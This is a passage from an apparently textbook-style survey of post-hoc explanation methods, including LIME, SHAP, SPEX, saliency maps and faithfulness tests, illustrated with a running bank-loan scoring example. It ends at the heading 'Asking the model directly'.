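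This happens because LIME divides values into ranges, and a coefficient compares the average output inside the applicant's range with the average outside it. Under the bank's original formula, each additional 1,000 euros of debt lowers the score by 2 points. Suppose that otherwise identical copies with debts of 5,000, 12,000 and 19,000 euros score 60, 46 and 32, and only the middle one lies in the applicant's range. If the other two have equal weights, their average is also 46, so debt gets a coefficient of zero. In Garreau and von Luxburg's version, changing the width shifts the weights between copies on either side of the range, and at certain widths the two sides cancel out exactly. In a later paper, they found that coefficients can also be zero at certain widths under the default settings.

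A very narrow width is also unreliable, because the weights of the altered copies become so small that the default ridge penalty outweighs them and pulls the coefficients towards zero. The loan coefficients would end up near 0 instead of 0.40 and 0.30. A variant called GLIME reduces this problem by drawing the copies close to the original, so most of them don't need tiny weights.

Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose the neighbourhood's width. For each prediction, OptiLIME searches for the width that best combines a close fit with stable results. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but a stable explanation may still describe a neighbourhood too wide or too narrow for the applicant's question.

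The bank could instead calculate the explanation at several widths and report only what stays the same. In the loan example, income's coefficient is 0.10 larger than debt's at every width, so the bank can tell the applicant that income raised the score more than debt did, but it can't give a single figure for how much either contributed.

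## SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Unlike LIME, SHAP has no neighbourhood width to set.

### Shapley's rule

Adam, Ben and Carl enter a quiz as a team and win $1 for each question their best player answers correctly. Adam gets 5 right, Ben 4 and Carl none, so they win $5. The prize can be divided by giving each man his Shapley value, which is the average increase in the prize when he joins the team, taken over all the orders in which the three could join one at a time. Adam adds $5 if he joins before Ben and $1 if he joins after him. Each happens in half of the orders, so Adam's Shapley value is $3. Ben adds $4 if he joins before Adam and nothing otherwise, so his is $2. Carl never adds anything, so his is $0.

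In general, let $N$ be the set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ the gain that a group $S$ can achieve without the others. Player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The bracket is what $i$ adds to the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three players it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the other two together.

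According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Shapley arrived at this formula by setting out conditions that a player's expected payoff should meet. In their usual form there are four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
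- Additivity: if the same people play two games, each person's share of the combined gain is the sum of their shares in the two games.

Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that these conditions determine the answer even if they apply only to games built from parts of the original one, so additivity makes sense even when there is only one gain to divide.

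### Features as players

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, after other researchers had used Shapley values to explain predictions. The players are the features, and the value of a group of features is the model's expected output when only those features are known. The gain to divide is therefore the prediction minus the average prediction.

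In the LIME example, the network predicted 0.30 for average income and debt, 0.50 for the bank applicant's income with average debt, 0.40 for average income with the applicant's debt, and 0.80 for the applicant's income and debt together. Here, 0.30 stands in for the average prediction.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
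| debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The shares add up to 0.50, which is exactly 0.80 − 0.30.

Lundberg and Lee pointed out that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number per feature. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions for such explanations. Local accuracy means the starting value and the features' numbers add up to the prediction. Missingness means an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its number does not fall.

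Consistency is easy to violate. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small decision trees that score the risk of a disease. Tree A gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. Tree B is the same except that it adds 10 for a cough. An older method by Saabas follows the patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its question. For a patient with both symptoms, when all four combinations are equally common, the results are:

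| | Fever, tree A | Cough, tree A | Fever, tree B | Cough, tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in tree B, yet the older method cuts its credit from 40 to 25, because tree B splits on cough first and the method uses only the order of the tree's splits.

Two papers tested whether people find Shapley's division natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed tree A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise above the average risk. An equal split was the most common answer. Lundberg and Lee ran similar tests, including one with the quiz prize, and found that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with rival methods. The problems were tiny and participants could see the rules, so the results are evidence that the division seems fair, but not that people can understand a neural network from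 its SHAP values.

### When LIME gives the same answer

LIME with equal weights also gave income 0.30 and debt 0.20. With two features, a feature can join only an empty group or a group of one, and both methods weight these two cases equally. But LIME's fitted line gives the applicant 0.75, whereas SHAP's values added to the baseline give exactly 0.80.

With three features, LIME and SHAP can give different numbers. LIME with equal weights averages a feature's effect over the four possible groups of the other two features, counting each group as 1/4. Shapley's formula counts the empty group and the full group as 1/3 each, and the two groups with one feature as 1/6 each. Suppose a network raises an applicant's score by 0.24, but only when income, debt and years in the job all have the applicant's own values. SHAP gives each feature 0.08, while LIME gives each 0.06, for a total of 0.18 instead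 of 0.24. With four or more features, the two methods can also rank the features differently.

Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. An altered copy in which $k$ of the $M$ features are present needs the weight

$$\pi(k)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

When $k$ is 0 or $M$, the weight is infinite, so the fitted line must pass through both the starting value and the prediction. With ten features, a copy with one feature present or one missing has a weight of 0.1, and a copy with five present has a weight of 0.0014, about 70 times less. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as more features are switched off. The regression with the new weights is called KernelSHAP.

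### Avoiding the full calculation

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the features. A model with $n$ features has $2^n$ subsets, which is about a million for 20 features and more than $10^{30}$ for 100. KernelSHAP therefore evaluates only a random sample of the subsets and estimates all the Shapley values in one regression. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three of 100. KernelSHAP came close to the true values with fewer model evaluations than an earlier method that estimated each feature's value separately.

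For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids sampling by sending all the subsets down each tree at once. Where a tree splits on income, subsets that contain income follow the branch that matches the applicant's income, while the others follow both branches, weighted by the share of training records that took each. TreeSHAP keeps a separate tally for each subset size because Shapley's weights depend on it. For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves, a depth of $D$ and $M$ features, this reduces the running time from the order of $TL2^M$ to $TLD^2$. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) removes a further factor of $D$.

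At that speed, analysts can explain every prediction in a dataset. They can then average the absolute SHAP values for each feature to measure its importance to the model as a whole.

### Combinations of words

A single number per feature doesn't show how features work together, so Lundberg and colleagues also define SHAP interaction values, which separate joint effects from individual ones. In the loan example, income alone adds 0.20 and debt alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50. The remaining 0.20 is the interaction, which ordinary SHAP values split equally between the two features.

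In text, a prediction can depend on the interaction between words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, though only the pair is positive. Earlier methods for finding interactions checked every combination up to a certain size, which was feasible for about 20 words, but a text of 100 words has 75 million groups of five.

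SPEX handles inputs of about 1,000 words by assuming that only a few combinations of words matter. It describes the model's output as a sum of effects of word groups and chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages sent over a noisy line. It can then identify the groups that matter from how the output changes, without trying every group. Kang and colleagues found that, on long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score words separately. For one question about a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way combination that SPEX found consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

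They also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In an altered version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the word "trolley". With SPEX, they found that "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley" jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that it was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

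SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for a 100-word text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using the fact that when a large combination of words matters, its smaller parts usually do too. In the paper's tests, removing one word from an important combination left another important combination over 80% of the time. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's outputs on masked texts, then extracts the important combinations from the trees. It reconstructed the model's outputs about 15–25% more faithfully than a lasso that scored words separately. Including the time to fit the trees, it was three to five times faster than SPEX at the same faithfulness.

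Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP's own reconstructions can have an $R^2$ below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average output. The three-feature network above shows how this happens. SHAP's shares imply a gain of 0.16 when two of the three features are present, but the true gain is 0. Over all eight combinations, SHAP's $R^2$ is −0.9, compared with 0.43 for LIME with equal weights. Shapley values divide one prediction exactly, but the four conditions don't require them to predict the output for other combinations well.

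ProxySPEX still needs thousands of model calls for a long text, and both methods can fail if many combinations matter at once. People also have to interpret the combinations, which is slow.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most disputes about SHAP concern $v(S)$, the output to expect when only some features are known. The bank's network can't score an application without a debt figure, so SHAP substitutes other values and averages the results. There are two main ways of choosing these values. The conditional version takes them from people who resemble the applicant in the known features. The marginal version takes them from everyone, ignoring any relationship between the known and missing features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, but KernelSHAP approximates it with the marginal one by assuming that the features are independent.

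*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows with a small example that the conditional version can credit a feature the model ignores. Adapted to the bank, suppose the records contain income from the application form and income from the tax return. Each is high (1) for half the applicants and low (0) for the rest, and the two always agree. The network's score is the income on the form. For an applicant with a high income, the score is 1 and the average is 0.5. Because the two figures always match, learning either one raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, so the conditional version gives each column 0.25. The marginal version gives the form 0.5 and the tax return 0, which reflects the fact that the network uses only the form.

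But the marginal version gets there by scoring applicants whose form and tax return disagree, and no such applicant exists. Suppose a second network adds five times the difference between the form and the tax return. The difference is always zero, so this network gives every real applicant the same score as the other one. For an applicant with a high income, the values are:

| Network | Conditional: form, tax return | Marginal: form, tax return |
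|---|---|---|
| uses only the form | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0 |
| also adds five times the difference | 0.25, 0.25 | 3.00, −2.50 |

The marginal values for the second network are large because of scores that nobody will ever receive. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe a common cause in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Analysts often add a feature calculated from two others, such as their product. If a record has the values 2 and 3, their product must be 6, but the marginal version combines the 2 and 3 with products from other people's records.

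Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version with a causal argument. To find out how an input affects the network's output, one changes that input and leaves the others alone. Income and tax returns may be related in the world, but only the numbers entered into the network cause the score. Setting one number by hand leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, and the marginal version calculates the effect of doing this. On this view, KernelSHAP's approximation was right and the theory behind it was wrong, so changing the software to follow the theory more closely would make it worse.

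They also ran experiments with linear models, in which the marginal values had smaller errors. The experiments add little to the argument, because they defined each feature's "true" contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which already assumes the marginal view.

The conditional version has its own use. An auditor looking for discrimination may want to give age some credit if the network uses years since the first job as a stand-in for it. However, the conditional version requires a model of how every subset of features relates to the rest, and its results depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a duplicated feature. Applied to the four loan scores, with an identical second income column, their formulas give:

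| | Income | Copy of income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 0.30 | – | 0.20 |
| With the copy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Debt now looks like the most important feature, though every applicant's score is the same as before. The combined credit for income also falls, from 0.30 to 0.27. Kumar and colleagues discuss one remedy, by Frye and others, which counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the bank knew that the second column was copied from the first, the copy would get no credit. But the explanation would then depend on how much the bank knew about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

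The marginal version seems the better choice for explaining what the network does with an application, because it always gives zero to a feature that the network ignores. But like LIME, it would create applications from newcomers without guarantors, so the bank would have to check how many of the filled-in applications could be real.

### Is it the right division?

Kumar and colleagues have another objection, which applies even when the features are independent. Additivity is the hardest of Shapley's conditions to justify, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient". It suits models that add up separate effects. Suppose instead that a model multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero. For an input of 10 and 0.1, the model outputs 1 and SHAP credits each feature with 0.5, although one is a hundred times larger than the other. SHAP splits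 every output of this model equally, so its values carry no information about the individual features.

An equal split is reasonable here because a product needs both factors, and replacing either with its average of zero makes the output zero. Most of the people who saw the fever and cough tree also chose an equal split. But the example does show that SHAP values are a poor guide to which change would alter a prediction most.

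A SHAP value does not show an applicant how changing a feature would affect their score. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single feature, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An applicant with $x=1$ scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the SHAP value is 2. Any change in $x$ would lower this applicant's score, but the positive SHAP value might lead them to think that a higher $x$ would raise it. A bank that wants to tell applicants what to change should use a counterfactual explanation.

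Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Better training might help, but the study is a reason to doubt that meeting the mathematical conditions is enough to make explanations useful.

### Irrelevant features with large values

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang reject the standard definition of SHAP values and use logic to define which features are relevant. A set of features guarantees a prediction if their values keep it the same whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

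Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, present a decision tree with four features that can each be 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. The values of features 2, 3 and 4 together guarantee this output, and feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet if all inputs are equally likely, feature 1 has the largest Shapley value for this prediction, 0.172, while the other three features have −0.120 each.

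The calculation is correct, and the dispute over absent features doesn't affect it because the features here are independent. The average output is 3/16. All three inputs with an output of 1 have feature 1 at 0, so learning that it is 0 doubles the average to 3/8. The other features then bring it down to 0. Feature 1's positive SHAP value accurately reflects the increase in the expected output. A defender of SHAP could answer that the other features have negative values, and only those point towards the actual output of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that feature 1 plays no part in producing or changing this output. They also find cases in which an irrelevant feature's value has the same sign as a relevant feature's and is larger.

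To find out how common these problems are, they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. They counted a function as having a problem if it occurred for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. The last column gives the share of all inputs affected, calculated from their totals.

| Problem | Functions | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
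| An irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.90% | 0.16% |

Misleading rankings are thus much rarer per prediction than the figures for functions suggest. Trained models also don't resemble a random choice from all possible functions. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones with any number of yes-or-no features, not just four. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for every even number of features from four upwards, there is a function for which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value and a relevant one gets zero on the same input. Marques-Silva and Huang add that the SHAP software may not estimate these values well. They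 report that their experiments in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) suggest little or no correlation between its results and exact Shapley values.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the most convincing example, which has only two features. The version here uses loan scores in place of the paper's numbers. Applicants with a guarantor score 60. Those without one score 70 if they have spent at least two years in the job and 30 if they haven't. All four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 55. An applicant with a guarantor and at least two years in the job scores 60. The guarantor raises the expected score from 55 to 60 if it is considered first, but lowers it from 65 to 60 if it is considered after the time in the job. SHAP averages these two effects, so it gives the guarantor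 0 and the time in the job the whole 5-point difference from the average score.

For this applicant, the reverse is true. A shorter time in the job would change nothing, while giving up the guarantor would raise the score to 70. The SHAP values are calculated correctly, but they explain the 5-point difference between this applicant's score and the average, not what determined the score.

### Proposed corrections

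*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes these failures to the choice of $v(S)$ and keeps Shapley's formula. It sets out properties that a better $v(S)$ should have, and suggests simple changes to the SHAP software that achieve some of them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) develops a new set of scores from the same idea, with a $v(S)$ modelled on voting. $v(S)$ is 1 if the group of features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, much as a group of voters either has a majority or doesn't. In the guarantor example, the guarantor scores 1 and the time in the job scores 0. In the tree with four features, feature 1 scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each.

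These scores show which features guarantee a prediction, but they no longer show how far each feature moved it or in which direction. They also work best for yes-or-no decisions. If every change in income or debt alters the network's score a little, only the two together guarantee a score of exactly 0.80, so each gets half the credit. Létoffé and colleagues address this by treating scores within a set tolerance of the original as the same. The bank would then have to choose the tolerance, and different tolerances could produce different explanations, as different widths did with LIME.

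*cc-Shapley* (2026) corrects a different problem, which arises when people use Shapley values to learn about the outcome itself, such as repayment, and not about a model. Observing the other features can create misleading associations between a feature and the outcome, so the method calculates what the feature would reveal about the outcome if someone had set the other features' values instead of just observing them. Except in simple cases, this requires a causal model of the features and the outcome. For instance, the bank would need to know whether a guarantor makes borrowers more likely to repay or only covers the payments they miss.

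## Testing whether post-hoc explanations are true to the model

When the bank's network rejects someone and an explanation blames the applicant's debt, the bank needs to check whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that debt really did lower the score in the network's calculation. An explanation may be convincing even if it is false. The bank also needs to check whether the explanation helps a loan officer or an applicant do anything better, since even a฀true explanation can be useless to them if it is just a full record of the network's multiplications.

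Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels:

| Level | Who takes part | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | people doing a real task | loan officers decide applications with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | often laypeople, doing a simplified task | volunteers read an explanation and guess the network's score |
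| Functionally-grounded | nobody | software measures how well a surrogate reproduces the network's scores |

Tests on real tasks give the strongest evidence but cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the explanations with ones written by people, a demanding baseline. They consider the third level most suitable once experiments with people have shown that the measured property matters. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, reports that researchers rarely use the first level.

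Tests of faithfulness belong to the third level because whether an explanation matches the network doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. Experiments on image networks have shown that people can badly misjudge faithfulness by eye.

### Scrambling the weights

Many methods explain an image network with a saliency map, a picture that shows how important each pixel was. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if such a map depends on what the network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the originals after each step. They did the same with smaller networks that recognised digits and clothing.

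Maps of plain gradients changed when layers were random, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight whole regions of a picture. But Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided Backprop, failed in the same way.

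Integrated gradients gave a more confusing result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been scrambled, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. With the signs included, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost immediately. This happens because the method multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a bright pixel of 0.9 and a dark one of 0.05 with average gradients of 2 and −1 get attributions of 1.8 and −0.05. If scrambling changes the gradients to −1.5 and 1, the attributions become −1.35 and 0.05. Both signs have flipped, but a map of absolute values still shows a bright pixel beside a dark one.

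Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training pictures and were no more accurate than chance on new ones, yet integrated gradients still produced maps with recognisable digits. An edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using any trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map will easily believe that the network used the bird to classify the picture.

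*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicates the verdict on Guided Backprop. It used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained different networks to recognise different objects. Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined each network's answer, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. When a picture contains only one object, an outline of that object can look right for any network.

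*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the scrambling test and found that methods that leave gradients unmodified, including DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks), responded to it. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image transformer. However, passing is only weak evidence that an explanation is true to the model, because a method that converted the weights into meaningless noise would also pass.

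### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct way to test a ranking of pixels is to delete the top-ranked ones and measure how much accuracy the network loses. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed that the simple version of this test is unreliable. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen images like them.

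For every test, Hooker and colleagues therefore removed the pixels ranked as most important from all the training and test pictures, trained five new networks from scratch, and measured their accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall sharply. They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than removing pixels at random, and often did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a picture, did not help. But squaring the maps before averaging them, or using their variance, worked far better than random removal on every dataset. Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain the improvement, but they noticed that these two variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

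This difference points to a weakness in the test. Retraining without one of the bank's two identical income columns does not reduce accuracy, so a faithful explanation that ranked that column highest would fail the test. Scattered pixels pose a similar problem, because their neighbours contain much of the same information. Hooker and colleagues remove increasing shares of the pixels partly to detect such cases, since accuracy should drop once no copies are left.

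*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels can also give the new network extra clues. A bird-shaped hole, for instance, is still recognisable as a bird.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Removing up to 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients, Guided Backprop or DeepSHAP did not reduce accuracy, whereas GradCAM identified important pixels.

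| Method | Map after scrambling the weights | Ranking after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | changes | no better than random |
| GradCAM | changes | good |
| Guided Backprop | hardly changes | no better than random |
| Integrated gradients | signs change, outline remains | no better than random |
| DeepSHAP | changes | poor |

Plain gradients pass the first test but fail the second, so passing one test is not enough to recommend a method. GradCAM does well on both, but it shows only roughly where the evidence is in the image.

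### When methods disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Most counted it as a disagreement if the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them different signs. Nearly all thought the numbers themselves could not be compared, since LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a prediction.

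Krishna and colleagues turned these views into measures. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of the $k$ most important features in two explanations, then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}.$$

Stricter versions of feature agreement count a shared feature only if its rank, its sign or both match. Suppose one method explains a rejection by debt (−), income (−) and years in the job (+), in that order, and another by debt (−), years in the job (−) and income (−). Their feature agreement is 1, their sign agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3.

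The team compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, text and images. For a network trained on criminal records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words at the same rank. Agreement on images depended on whether the methods ranked large patches or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 on pixels.

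In a separate online study, 25 people chose which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, for several pairs. They chose KernelSHAP most often, in two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it had been published, and about another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is especially risky if the purpose is to find out whether a model has learned something wrong. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

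Disagreement between two explanations doesn't prove that either is false. We can use the bank's original formula to compare the rejected applicant with an approved one who earns 10,000 euros more, owes 3,000 euros less and has spent one more year in the job.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (points per 1,000 euros or per year) | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Share of the 19-point gap between the applicants | −10 | −6 | −3 |

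The two rows rank the features in opposite orders, though both accurately describe a formula that anyone can read. The first row shows the effect of a small change, and the second shows the difference between two people. The bank has to decide which of these it wants to know before it can say one method is better.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would spare practitioners some confusion, but it wouldn't prove that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can give the same wrong explanation.

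### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran a standard analysis, deliberately without correcting for its thousands of comparisons, and found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Meloux and colleagues named their paper, which warns about explanations of random networks, after this experiment.

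They recommend analysing many randomised copies of a network in the same way as the trained one. If $T$ measures how good the explanation of the trained network is, and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ are the results for $B$ random copies, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

A small $p$ means that random networks seldom do as well as the trained one. If three of 100 random copies match or beat it, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

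Meloux and colleagues tried this on probes trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on the same layer of randomised copies of BERT. Random layers mix up a review's words without destroying all the information in them, so a probe can still tell "superb" from "awful".

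For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies. A third experiment used place names and a small model called Pythia-160m. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates from the word embeddings, before any of the model's layers had processed them. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model clearly beat the random networks, so training had added some geographical information, although much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

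A harder problem is that several explanations can fit a trained network equally well. Meloux and colleagues give an example with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1 and two components, $A$ and $B$, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Switching off $B$ doesn't change the output, so $A$ seems to explain it, but switching off $A$ doesn't change it either, so $B$ seems to explain it just as well. More data of this kind would never show which explanation is right, and preferring the shortest one wouldn't help, since both have one component.

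Forcing the components to particular values does help distinguish the candidate explanations. If $A$ alone produced the output, setting $A$ to 0 would always give 0, but the network still outputs 1 when $X$ is 1. If $B$ alone produced it, setting $A$ to 1 would have no effect, but it makes the output 1 even when $X$ is 0. Only an explanation that includes both components fits both results. In large networks, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

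Many of these experiments used models that are now old or very small, including ResNet-50 and BERT, so their rankings of individual methods may not hold for current models. Comparison with random networks is still needed, as Meloux and colleagues cite work that found apparently interpretable features when applying sparse autoencoders to random transformers. The comparison is also practical for large models because it requires no retraining, and 20 random copies are enough for a $p$ below 0.05. A variant that needs less compute scrambles only one block of layers.

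### What attributions cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that does not depend on any particular network. They consider someone who has a feature attribution for one input and wants to know how the model behaves near it. Would a slightly higher income raise this applicant's score? Does the score depend on income at all? Their theorem has three main conditions:

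- Completeness: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for a baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- A rich enough class of models: whatever behaviour someone wants to detect near the input, the class contains models that behave that way there and follow various combinations of straight lines elsewhere.

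SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions, and neural networks of reasonable size meet the third. The baseline must also include values outside the range around the input that the person is asking about.

Now take any two possible behaviours near the input, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. Let a rule decide between them using only the attributions. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly recognises a rising score, and its sensitivity is the same for a falling one, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

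$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof works by building models that differ in exactly the behaviour of interest but have the same attribution. Here are two possible networks for the bank, with straight lines between the incomes shown:

| Income | 30,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 | 42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
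| Score, network A | 36 | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| Score, network B | 36 | 48 | 46 | 44 |

The applicant earns 40,000 and the baseline is 30,000. With one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which for both networks is the score of 46 at the applicant's income minus the score of 36 at the baseline, or 10. But earning another 1,000 euros would raise the applicant's score by one point under network A and lower it by one under network B. If both networks instead scored 56 at an income of 30,000, the attribution would become −10, even though their behaviour near the applicant would be unchanged. Linearity keeps the income attribution the same when a model also adds functions of other features.

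This result covers the worst case, so attributions could still be informative about most networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested this. In one family of very simple formulas, the sign of the attribution did not match the direction of the model's response for between a quarter and half of the formulas. They then trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

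People do use attributions to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The earlier objection that a positive SHAP value doesn't mean a higher feature value would help therefore applies to real research as well as to odd examples.

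The theorem still allows several uses of attributions. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction exactly among the features. For a linear model, attributions show how the model responds to each feature. Plain gradients correctly describe the effect of sufficiently small changes in any smooth model. Someone who knows that a network's output always rises with income has information that the theorem assumes is missing. Using a larger network does not avoid the theorem, because it only makes the third condition easier to meet.

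### Asking the model directly

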